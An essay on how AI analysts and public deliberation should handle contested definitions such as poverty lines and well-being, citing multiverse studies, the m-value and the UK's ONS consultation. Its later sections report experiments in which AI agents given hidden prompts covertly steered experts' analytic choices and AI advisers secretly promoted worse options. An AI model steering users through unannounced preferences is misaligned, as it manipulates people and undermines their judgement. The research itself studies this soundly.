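Official use is the easiest rule to apply and the hardest to manipulate. It would give both rows for the five households, since both kinds of line are official. It would work much worse for health care need if every health system measured need by cost, because the finding would then be reported under only that definition.

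A rule based on what affected people think could catch that, because sick patients with low bills would object. It would also include religious conceptions of well-being only where they are relevant. Knowledge of God belongs in a study of monastery life if the monks say a good life consists of it, but hardly in a study of commuting. However, somebody has to find out what people think, for example through public deliberation, and an AI analyst working alone could only guess.

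If the definitions in a table must differ in substance, an analyst can't fill it with fixed poverty lines, because each value judgement gets only one row. This requirement removes duplicates but doesn't show which judgements belong in the table. For example, defining poverty as owning few chairs would meet the requirement because it differs in substance from every other row, but it wouldn't belong there.

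Looking for the widest range of verdicts, by contrast, finds the definitions that could change a reader's mind, but it is a bad way to decide which definitions are admissible. With enough imagination, an analyst can find a definition that makes almost any programme look like a failure. A lobbyist could use this method to cast doubt on every inconvenient finding.

The rules work better in sequence. An AI analyst can first group the candidate definitions by the value judgement each relies on, then drop any judgement that no official body uses and no affected group defends. It should compare the verdicts only after that, and if there isn't room for every row, it should keep the rows whose verdicts differ. It can order the rows by a rule fixed in advance, such as putting the most widely used definition first. When the verdicts conflict, including both in the headline matters more than the order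 of the rows.

Even with rules for which definitions are admissible, an analyst that has already seen that poverty rises under the relative line may find reasons to call that line inadmissible, and nobody could tell from the final table. Drawing up the list of definitions before calculating any results prevents this.

### Having AI agents list and run the alternatives

Gao and Xiao (*When AI Analysts Disagree*, 2026) built a system that separates these steps. They first ran a pilot study in which 150 Claude Code agents estimated the trend in six features of the stock market, using the same ten years of data. Agents who measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice of measure alone explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of the volume trend. It was the most extreme of the six cases,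 and for one of the others the most important choice explained only 14%.

Review by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the spread narrowed sharply within some groups, apparently because the agents were imitating what they had read. But 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

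Gao and Xiao concluded that running more and more analysts is wasteful, because most of them rediscover the same forks. In their system, which they call agentic multiverse analysis, different agents take on different jobs:

1. One agent reproduces the published estimates of a paper from its data and code.
2. Another lists the forks and the options at each, tying every option to a variable or file in the data.
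3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It then selects the most consequential decisions, usually four to eight, and fixes the method for testing significance, all before the system has calculated any alternative estimates.
4. A fourth writes a program that runs the selected combinations.
5. A fifth checks the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.
6. A sixth looks up what the paper's authors wrote about the forks that mattered most, and another agent writes the report.

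They tried this on ten papers from a leading management journal and got 1,755 estimates, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The estimates mostly matched the published results in direction, but often not in statistical significance. The share of analyses that matched on both ranged from zero to 78%.

The papers mostly did not discuss the choices that could most easily overturn their conclusions. Five papers made a specific claim about a choice, for instance that it did not affect the results, which their own data contradicted. When authors had identified and explained an important choice, the assessment often supported them. The ten papers are not a random sample, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that readers can't rely on authors to mention the choices that matter, or to be right about the ones they mention.

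Most of the decisive choices were technical, such as how to group observations when calculating standard errors. The choice closest to a value presupposition was one paper's definition of its outcome. The conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition and in 2% of those that used an alternative, although the paper had described the result as robust to that choice. Gao and Xiao don't say what the outcome was, to protect the original authors, so we can't tell whether the two definitions reflect different values. The two percentages are still a good model for side-by-side reporting, because each definition has its own row and the percentage in that row summarizes the technical variation.

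The agent that rates the options follows a rubric that requires each option to be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The last condition would remove most of the ten fixed poverty lines. Statistical validity hardly helps in choosing between a fixed line and a relative one, since both are easy to calculate correctly. The agent would have to choose between them on theoretical justification, and so would be making the value judgement itself.

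AI models agree less about such questions than about statistics. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole assessment with another company's model, the two models gave the same rating to 74% of the matching options about estimation methods, but to only 60% of those about what to measure and in whom. They reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On one of the other four, the new model never proposed a control that the original system had included in every analysis, and the survival rate came out at 46% instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists from several models. For definitions, it would make sense to include lists from people too, particularly those the research is about.

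The data also limit the system. If a survey covers only households that applied for help, no agent can calculate 60% of the national median from it, so the relative definition will be missing from the list. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their method can't establish whether a paper's original measures capture the intended concepts. An analyst should therefore name any important definition it couldn't calculate, even though the row for it would have no result.

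### The m-value

Miao and colleagues offer a way to summarise a large set of analyses in one number. Their m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could have run instead. To interpret a p-value, we imagine repeating one analysis on new data. To interpret an m-value, we imagine other analyses of the same data. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from some distribution of acceptable analyses, then

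*m* = 2 × the smaller of Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) and Pr(*T* ≥ *t*).

For example, if 2 of 100 analyses give a result at or below the reported one, *m* is 0.04. A small *m* means that the reported result is far out in one tail.

Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap, which adds a neutral persona to the opposed ones from their experiment. The distribution consists of every model the agents try that passes an AI review, rather than only the agents' preferred ones. For the immigration question, this cost about $100.

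Miao and colleagues used the m-value to assess 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and about 1% a value below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. They see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

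That is possible, but people may also analyse data differently from AI agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that no agent had tried. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, all 150 agents fitted the same general kind of trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this difference. A human result can therefore be rare among AI analyses because no agent tried the method behind it. Miao and colleagues repeated the exercise with Codex, and 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This suggests that the finding isn't peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't rule out that both systems overlook the same methods.

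The m-value has a deeper problem when the analyses use different definitions. Take the claim that poverty rose by one household. In the set where ten of the eleven poverty lines are fixed, only one line gives that result, so *m* is 2 × 1/11, or 0.18. In the set where ten are relative, five lines do, so *m* is 2 × 5/11, or 0.91. The data are the same, but the claim looks somewhat unusual in the first set and entirely typical in the second. Miao and colleagues state that an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated distribution. When definitions reflect different values, choosing the distribution means deciding how much weight to give each set of values.

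Letting AI analysts supply the weights doesn't solve this, because how often they use a definition depends partly on which model they run. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures for market efficiency, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. For trading volume, 34 of 35 Codex agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who took the majority's definition of trading volume as correct would therefore choose a different one depending on which company's agents they used.

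Even if every model used the same definition, this would only show that the definition is common among models, perhaps because it is common in their training text. Cost could be the measure of health care need that AI analysts use most and still be a bad one. A definition that the agents rarely use may be the one that most people in the study hold. Whether a definition is legitimate depends on the reasons for it and on whether the people it affects could accept it, and counting analyses reveals neither.

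The m-value is more useful *within* a definition, where the remaining choices are mostly technical. For the anti-poverty programme, an analyst could give reasons for choosing the fixed and relative lines, report each in its own row, and calculate a separate m-value for each row. This would check that neither result depends on an unusual technical choice, such as how to fill in missing incomes.

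## Letting the public choose a contested definition

One way to find out whether people could accept a definition that affects them is to ask them. Alexandrova would go further and let them help to choose it. Her argument applies when a finding holds under one admissible definition and fails under another, as with the five households. It has five steps:

1. More data will not show which definition is right, because the disagreement is about values.
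2. So whoever picks the definition also picks the values behind the finding.
3. Governments, charities and health services act on such findings, sometimes in ways people can't refuse.
4. In a democracy, people should have a say in the values that others use to govern them.
5. So the people whom a finding may affect should have a say in the definition.

Step 3 is easy to overlook because a definition seems harmless until somebody uses it. Alexandrova and Fabian's *Democratising Measurement* gives an example from the UK, where economists identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. If the state makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefit, people who care more about decent housing have to live with a definition of wellbeing they never chose. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that scientists may sometimes choose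 the definition themselves, such as when the research is far from practical use.

Step 4 covers only values. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder notes that nobody should vote on whether Covid vaccines prevent infection, but the public should have a say in how confident we must be that they work before making them available.

Some economists think measuring life satisfaction already gives people a say, because respondents judge their lives by their own standards. In Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy*, Alexandrova replies that a satisfaction score measures how well people think they are doing, not what they think matters. Someone can be content with her own life and still want the government to put justice first.

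A better objection is that voters already had a say when they elected the minister. If an analyst shows her that poverty fell against a fixed line but rose against a relative one, she can choose between the two measures, and voters can judge her choice at the next election. That may be enough for a single decision with two well-known options, but it works less well when nobody has agreed which definitions to include, or when the public learns of the finding from a headline that has room for only one.

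### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of the public discusses a policy question in small groups with a trained moderator. Experts brief the participants beforehand, and the organisers compare opinions before and after. Alexandrova proposes running such polls on the presuppositions of mixed claims. Participants would hear the options for defining well-being, for example, with the moral and practical advantages of each, and would try to agree under voting rules of their own choosing. She would include four groups:

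- scholars who take different approaches to well-being, such as philosophers and anthropologists
- the researchers who collect the data and do the measuring
- the officials and others who will use the results
- a representative sample of the people whom those uses are likely to affect.

She includes the experts for what they know about values. She includes the people affected because others can use information about their well-being to dominate them, and because scientists have often dismissed what non-experts know.

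Alexandrova does not say how large each group should be or how the participants should reach a decision, and either could change the outcome. If the four groups were equal in size and took a majority vote, the people affected would have only a quarter of the votes. The participants should also choose the poverty line before anyone calculates the results, because if they already knew that poverty fell against the fixed line, they might choose according to whether they liked the programme.

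She admits that such polls would be expensive and difficult to organise, and might not produce anything useful. She doesn't claim to know whether they would be worth it, but it seems wrong to her not to try.

### The UK's debate on national well-being

Alexandrova's main example is a consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). In November 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, invited the National Statistician to develop measures of national well-being, and the ONS spent almost five months asking the public "What matters to you?" The ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011) reports that about 7,250 people took part in 175 events and that the ONS received some 34,000 contributions in all, including more than 7,900 completed questionnaires. The attendance figure is uncertain, since Oman's *‘Free-text’ and ‘forced-choices’* quotes a later ONS publication that gives 2,750.

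The most common answers were health, good relationships, job satisfaction and economic security, and the environment. The ONS then published a draft set of measures and asked whether it was complete and had the right balance of objective and subjective measures. The final set, organized into ten domains, combined life satisfaction, happiness and a sense of meaning with statistics such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

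Alexandrova thinks this measure has arguably passed the kind of test she has in mind. That seems generous, because many people only filled in a questionnaire or a postcard, without a briefing or any attempt to reach agreement with people who saw things differently. The ONS itself warned that the findings did not necessarily represent the UK population. According to CLES's *Well-Being Matters* (2011), most of the events were aimed at academics, practitioners and people already involved in well-being work. History of Emotions Blog's *Is there more to well-being than economics* (2011) called the method "rather haphazard". HR Magazine reported criticism that the programme cost £2 million a year and had produced some obvious findings.

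The ONS also had a lot of influence over the answers, because the main questions came with lists of options. When people answered in their own words, they mentioned religion, especially Christianity, considerably more than the ONS had expected. None of the ten domains is about religion, and neither are any of the 60 measures the ONS now lists. The ONS may have had good reasons for leaving religion out, since religious groups could have been unusually active in the debate. But participants couldn't decide what the ONS would do with their answers.

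The ONS reviewed the measures between October 2022 and March 2023. It received 120 responses to a survey of users and other interested parties, asked a sample of adults in Great Britain what mattered to them, and commissioned focus groups with LGBT+, Black and Arab people, who are more likely to report low well-being (ONS, 2023). It added 22 measures, including one of income inequality, and removed six, raising the total from 44 to 60. But it had decided early on that the ten domains still represented national well-being and that changing them was outside the scope of the review, so the public could influence the measures more than the domains.

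Alexandrova says that the ONS settled the experts' disputes partly by including as many items as it practically could. This avoids imposing one group's view, but if life satisfaction and anxiety both rise, someone who wants to know whether the nation is doing better still has to decide which matters more. ONS (2023) also planned to explore whether it needed a smaller set of measures that would be easier to communicate, but choosing that set would reopen the disputes.

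### Defining "thriving" with a charity

Alexandrova and Fabian tried a more intensive method with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants to people in financial trouble and helps them claim benefits. Turn2us wanted to know what thriving means for these people and whether its work helped them thrive.

The researchers first surveyed the charity's users and received 1,550 responses. The survey asked an open question about what thriving meant to them and what other people misunderstood about it. The researchers then formed a working group with equal numbers of people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, Turn2us employees and academics. Each member interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups, for a total of 23 interviews. The academics identified themes in the interviews, and the whole group debated and revised them until it agreed on a theory of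 thriving.

The charity's board commented on the theory, and 12 more people with experience of financial hardship examined it at a workshop. They mostly asked for changes to the wording. The researchers then used a second survey to ask the charity's users to endorse the result. The project paid participants the equivalent of the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

This was much closer to deliberation than the ONS debate, and it started without a fixed list of answers. It produced a definition and some possible survey questions, but no validated scale for measuring thriving. Turn2us had found existing measures unsuitable because some questionnaires were too long for someone desperate for money, and questions about subjective well-being didn't detect the changes its help made. It preferred to develop new measures gradually as it used the theory. The case is good evidence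 that people with very different backgrounds can agree on a definition. Without a comparison, it can't show that the definition is better than one the academics would have written alone.

Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that this method may not suit national statistics, and that participation can become a box-ticking exercise or a form of public relations. They also accept that involving the public may produce technically weaker measures, but they point out that technical standards can override people's judgement. For example, patients may consider an ability crucial to their quality of life, but researchers may drop the question about it because the answers have the wrong statistical properties.

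Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, thinks the technical problem is more serious. To compare changes on a ten-point scale of well-being, researchers have to show that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Physicists often needed decades or centuries to develop scales with this property, so it would be surprising if researchers could build one around each community's values. Early earthquake scales used effects that mattered to people, such as "general panic". Ohnesorge argues that seismologists achieved precise measurement only by leaving such concerns out.

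His objection has less force for poverty, because anyone can count the households below a line, whoever drew it. It does apply to well-being, but it applies to the experts' scales too, since Ohnesorge doubts that researchers have shown well-being to be measurable in this sense. So there is reason to be careful with well-being numbers whoever chooses the definition.

### Using the public's values without a forum

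In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder proposes that scientists use the public's values for their main results and put an analysis based on other values in an appendix. To learn what the public values, they could use opinion surveys, referendums or deliberative exercises that have already been held. He would also adjust the answers by "filtering" out values that are illegitimate in a democracy, such as racist ones, and by "laundering" the answers to correct for false beliefs. For example, some people might reject a relative poverty line because they think it makes poverty impossible to eliminate, although everyone could have more than 60% of the median income.

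Schroeder's main example is the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study, which reported that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11% of the world's disease burden. Without discounting and age weighting, the figure was 5.6%. The researchers calculated both figures but emphasized the higher one. Under Schroeder's rule, the headline figure would have depended on the public's views on discounting and age weighting.

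He prefers this to disclosing value choices. He counts more than ten choices that noticeably affected the study, and readers can't work out how they interact, so disclosure often amounts to a warning. He accepts that disclosure can work if readers can understand the choice, the alternative and the effect on the result. A complete flag gives readers all three, so flagging can meet this condition if there are only a few flags.

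Schroeder also differs from Alexandrova and Fabian over whose values count. They worked with the people who would use or be subject to the measure, while he would normally use the whole public's values. He argues that readers could then trust a competent study without examining its methods, and that an environmentalist and an industrialist would start from the same headline result. But he concedes that this suits public decisions better than private ones. Suppose a study finds a pesticide safe by the public's standard of acceptable risk. Someone unusually cautious about her health should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably want a stricter analysis before using it in her own garden.

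### Majorities and compromises

A majority can also impose a definition on people who have good reason to reject it. *Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* (2023) describes a case from Montana, where the elected legislature ordered a reduction in the number of wolves in 2021 and a commission appointed by the elected governor carried it out after public hearings. The state's scientists used population models that treated wolves as interchangeable, so killing a pack's leader counted the same as killing a sick, low-ranking animal. That suited hunters, but not the people who travel to Yellowstone to watch particular wolves. The two sides continued to distrust each other despite the hearings.

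Schroeder says that if opinion in a divided society forms two clusters, there may be two democratic values. But then scientists would presumably report two headline results, and would no longer speak with the single voice he hoped for. For poverty, they would publish figures for both the fixed and the relative line. His proposal therefore comes close to side-by-side reporting where people disagree most.

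The other case is harder for Schroeder. In 1908 the US government created a bison refuge on land it had taken from the Flathead Reservation, and for about a century it excluded the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes from managing the herd. The refuge reflected the idea that nature should be kept apart from people, an idea the tribes did not share. To protect such minorities, Schroeder would filter out prejudice and sometimes give extra weight to groups that have suffered exclusion. He would let scientists overrule the public only when its values conflict with the equality that gives democracy its authority. On his view, scientists should refuse to treat Black patients' reports of pain as less reliable than White patients', but they would have to accept a public view that gives animal welfare little weight, even if it is badly wrong.

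*Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* rejects both safeguards as inadequate. Filtering does seem too weak here. It would exclude openly racist objections to tribal management, but not the view that nature should be kept apart from people, because that view doesn't deny anyone's equality. Giving some groups extra weight would help more, but somebody would have to decide which groups and how much.

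A compromise avoids choosing one side but can hide the disagreement. Suppose a forum can't agree on which of two poverty lines to use, so it averages the number of people below each. If one count falls from two to one while the other rises from one to two, the average is 1.5 both times. The official finding would be that poverty did not change, which supporters of either line would think was wrong. If a forum remains divided, it would do better to publish both definitions and the number of people who supported each.

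### Standing definitions for AI analysts

No public forum could keep up with AI analysts. Gao and Xiao's system assessed a published paper for a median of $56, while Turn2us needed two surveys, 23 interviews and a workshop to define one word. It would be more realistic for the public to deliberate occasionally and produce standing definitions that AI systems use in many studies. Schroeder similarly suggests that, for human scientists, scientific societies should find out what the public values on questions that come up often, because individual research groups lack the resources and it would be confusing if each used its own definitions.

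Some definitions that could serve as defaults already exist. The ONS counts people as having a relatively low income if their household has less than 60% of the median after housing costs. An AI analyst in the UK could use this definition, say where it came from, and flag when a rival definition would change the reader's decision. Schroeder would put the rival result in an appendix, but a result that reverses the headline finding should appear beside it. The result under the standing definition can still come first.

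A standing definition would have to be quite detailed. Suppose a forum chose 60% of the median but didn't discuss housing costs, and the five households pay 1, 1, 6, 8 and 15 for housing both before and after the programme.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5, 9, 12, 20, 40 | 7, 11, 20, 30, 60 |
| Income after housing costs | 4, 8, 6, 12, 25 | 6, 10, 14, 22, 45 |
| 60% of the median after housing costs | 4.8 | 8.4 |
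| Poor households after housing costs | 1 | 1 |

After housing costs, the number of poor households stays at one instead of rising to two. The forum would have chosen between fixed and relative lines, but the analyst would still have to decide whether to deduct housing costs, and that decision determines the result. The forum could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons. If it chose a relative line because everyone should be able to afford an ordinary social life, the analyst has a reason to deduct housing costs, since people can't spend their rent on anything else. The analyst should still flag the deduction, because the forum did not decide it.

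Standing definitions also have drawbacks. They could make AI analysts even more uniform, so that a bad definition would affect thousands of studies. They can become outdated. The ONS, for example, took more than ten years to review its measures and then left the domains unchanged. They may also suit some purposes badly, as Turn2us found with existing measures of well-being. LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) reports Basso and Alexandrova's argument that measures of economic inequality have to satisfy competing demands, which calls for compromises case by case. An AI analyst should therefore be able to depart from a standing definition, provided it explains why and also gives the result under the standing definition. Each definition needs a date and a version number, so that nobody mistakes a revision for a change in poverty.

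AI could also make the deliberation cheaper by briefing participants, interviewing thousands of them in their own words and calculating what each option would mean for households like theirs. *The thick and thin of public involvement* (Tennison, 2025) distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects people's surface-level instincts, from "thick" involvement, which asks them to think hard about something complicated. Thousands of short chats with a model could easily be thin. Some of the organisers' influence over how the options are framed would also pass to the model. If it reduced 34,000 comments to ten themes, its summary would determine whether religion was one of them. Participants should therefore be able to check and correct the summary, as participants in the workshop did with the theory of thriving.

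Having a model predict what the public would choose would be even quicker, but nobody outside the model's developer would have a say. If no public forum has met to choose the definition, an AI analyst should report whether the definition was its own choice or that of the researcher who instructed it.

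## How readers respond to disclosed values

An analyst who flags a definition leaves the last step to the reader, who is supposed to judge the finding by her own values. For the flag on the five households to work, four things have to happen:

1. She notices the flag.
2. She understands that it describes two ideas of poverty, rather than a margin of error or a mistake.
3. She works out what follows for her. If she thinks being poor means falling too far behind others, poverty rose.
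4. She changes her conclusion to match.

If 80% of the readers who reach each of the four steps complete it, only 41% (0.8⁴) complete all four. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on flags of this kind, so the evidence for each step comes from research on related questions. There is also an older argument about whether readers should hear about scientists' values at all.

### Arguments for and against telling readers

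One argument for transparency is that honesty requires it. Elliott considers the worry that scientists who are allowed to pursue aims besides truth could ignore evidence to make money or help a political cause. One of his replies is that scientists have obligations to the people who rely on them. If readers expect accuracy to come first, scientists have to put it first or make it very clear that they haven't. For example, scientists who want a climate model to predict local rainfall as well as possible may have to accept worse predictions of global temperature. That could be sensible, but anyone using the model for global temperature needs to know. Similarly, someone who reads "poverty fell" probably expects this to be true of poverty as she understands it.

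Another argument is that transparency lets readers disagree with part of a study without rejecting the rest. McKaughan and Elliott call this "backtracking" in *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing* (2013). Readers who can see where a value judgement came in can go back to that point and work out what they would have concluded with a different one. A complete flag makes this easy, because the analyst has already calculated the result under the alternative judgement.

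The philosopher Stephen John argues against a general duty of transparency in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Most people can't check scientific claims themselves, so they have to rely on scientists.
2. Whether they do so depends partly on how they think scientists ought to work.
3. Many people have a false picture of this.
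4. When they learn how scientists really work, it doesn't match the picture.
5. So some of them stop believing claims that they had good reason to believe.

John's main example is the 2009 leak of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Some members of the public were shocked by how the scientists talked about their data and critics. Official inquiries found no fraud, and the evidence for climate change was as strong as before, but the emails gave people a reason to doubt it.

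The same could happen with flags. Suppose a reader thinks proper science contains no value judgements, and she learns from a flag that a study of unemployment made one by defining well-being as life satisfaction. She may then dismiss the study as politics, even though unemployment seems to harm well-being on every major conception of it.

Intemann replies to such objections in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication* (2024). She accepts that transparency about values isn't enough to secure warranted trust, but argues that nobody has shown that keeping quiet works better. The leaked emails arguably support her, since a leak was a bad way for people to learn about ordinary scientific practice. John could answer that most value judgements never leak. But a definition in published code is easy to find, especially now that anyone can ask an AI agent to look for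 it.

We could also try to correct the false picture. That would remove the source of the problem, but it could take years, and people have to decide whom to believe in the meantime. A flag can help a little by explaining that anyone who counts the poor has to choose a poverty line. Readers who know this are less likely to take the flag as an admission of bias.

John's objection also depends on readers losing *warranted* trust. For the five households, a reader who thinks of poverty as falling behind others should not conclude from these incomes that poverty fell, so she loses no warranted trust when the flag changes her mind. The objection is much stronger when a finding holds under every admissible definition, because a flag could then lead some readers to stop believing the finding without correcting anyone. The decision test doesn't require a flag in those cases. If the analyst still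 wants to state the definition, it can add that the result is the same under the others.

This doesn't completely answer John, because a reader who learns that one poverty figure depends on a value judgement may start to distrust figures that don't, or scientists in general. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Experiments on scientists who declare their values

*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments, each with about 500 US residents, on how people react to scientists who state their values. Participants read about a scientist's conclusions on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics. In some versions, the scientist also declared a priority, such as protecting public health or promoting economic growth.

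Declaring values could make a scientist less credible to participants. The effect depended on whether the participant shared those values, whether the scientist also recommended a policy, and whether the conclusion went against the scientist's declared priority. For example, a scientist who puts economic growth first might conclude that BPA is harmful.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first of these experiments with about a thousand US adults. They again found that people trusted a scientist who concluded that BPA was harmful more than one who concluded that it was safe. But having the same values as the scientist did not have the effect it had seemed to have in 2017. Participants tended to trust a scientist who prioritised public health more than one who prioritised economic growth, whatever their own priorities.

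Which values scientists declare seems to matter more than whether they declare any. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers and colleagues, 2017) is consistent with this. In that experiment, 1,235 Americans read a post by a fictional climate scientist, who gave information in some versions and called for action in others. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

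These results give some support to John's worry, since people sometimes trust a scientist less after learning about the scientist's values. But the results don't show that disclosing values generally reduces trust, and one of the main findings of the first study did not replicate.

They also provide little evidence about flags on definitions, because a declaration of values doesn't show which choices those values affected. A declaration only lets readers trust the scientist more or less, while a complete flag lets them reject the headline even if they fully trust the analyst's arithmetic.

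Average trust can also fail to distinguish a flag that informs readers from a caveat that only makes them doubtful. Suppose 100 people read that poverty fell. For 60 of them, being poor means lacking necessities, and for the other 40 it means falling too far behind others. Without a flag, all 100 believe the headline, though it is true only under the first definition. A complete flag that everybody understands would lead the 40 to conclude that poverty rose, leaving 60 who believe the headline. A vague caveat might also leave 60 who believe it, but by making 40% of each group doubt the headline, whatever they think poverty is.

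| What readers see | Readers who believe poverty fell | Readers whose conclusion fits their own idea of poverty |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 100 | 60 |
| Complete flag | 60 | 100 |
| Vague caveat | 60 | 52 |

The complete flag and the vague caveat reduce belief in the headline by the same amount. But the flag leaves everyone with the conclusion that fits their own view of poverty, while the caveat leaves slightly more people with the wrong conclusion than saying nothing would, because it dissuades 24 people who should have believed the headline and only 16 who shouldn't have. An experiment on flags should therefore ask each reader what she thinks poverty is and check whether her conclusion fits. Ideally, researchers would ask well before she reads the report, because the question might draw her attention to the choice.

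### Whether experts notice the choices their AI agent favours

The most relevant evidence on whether people notice value choices comes from a study of analysts rather than readers. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue a subsidised advice service for its members. The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour and had to make four decisions on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

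| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

Both options were defensible each time. The method of comparison is a technical matter, but the weighting is close to a value presupposition. Suppose one large farm grows 80% of the crop and two small farms grow 10% each. The service raises productivity by 6% on the large farm and lowers it by 2% on each small one. The average gain is 4.4% if farms are weighted by production and about 0.7% if they count equally. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3–4%, so it would expand the service if it saw the first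 figure and discontinue it if it saw the second. The choice of weighting depends on whether the board cares about the total harvest or about how its typical member is doing.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent its side in a hidden prompt, which also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it opposed it. The 92% that Zhang and Coston cite is for the productivity measure alone.

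The agent was also assigned a side on the final recommendation, where its influence was smaller (17 points) and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore have a large effect on a policy without arguing for it, by influencing what the analyst measures and how she weights it.

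The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, while 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

#### What the agent disclosed

The agent argued openly for the option it preferred. But a coin flip had determined that preference, and *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that none of the analysts suspected this. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

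The analysts usually got two parts of a flag, the operationalisation and a case for it, but not a case for the plausible alternative. We can't tell from the experiment whether presenting both sides would have made a difference, because no analysts were assigned an agent that did so. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's opinion first, but they did not test either idea. Turner thinks that users can instruct an agent to make its choices explicit and explain why the user might choose differently.

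Asking analysts for their opinion first may not be enough. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Analysts who already have a view are still likely to give it up if they hear arguments only for the other side.

#### How far the result extends

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Both options were defensible, and the analysts knew causal inference but were new to farming, so many probably had no reason to prefer yield per hectare. An analyst with no preference loses little by taking advice. But the farmers might have a preference, and the analyst who signs the report is supposed to decide on their behalf.

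Herdağdelen and colleagues had also told the agent to take sides, and their study used a single task with artificial data. Agents without such instructions may argue less, but they aren't neutral. Cornelißen reports that an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If analysts follow ordinary agents even half as readily, many will end up with the same definitions.

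*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. It also reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, which is a good reason to keep using agents. An analyst who gives up the agent to protect her own value judgements might therefore apply the weighting she wants but get the wrong estimate.

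People without special training don't seem to notice an adviser's hidden aims either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called one type of steering adviser helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Promoting a worse option is different from favouring one of two defensible definitions. But if people don't notice that they are being steered towards a worse option, they are unlikely to notice an unannounced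 value judgement in otherwise good advice.

### Understanding a flag and acting on it

Noticing the flag is the easiest step to help readers with, because an analyst can put it next to the headline. But readers may stop reading warnings they see too often. Whether they understand a flag they have noticed depends a good deal on its wording.

The best comparison is with research on uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain tended to reduce trust more. This suggests that "poverty rose from one household to two by another common measure" would reduce a reader's trust less than "other definitions may give different results".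 The first statement is also more useful to the reader.

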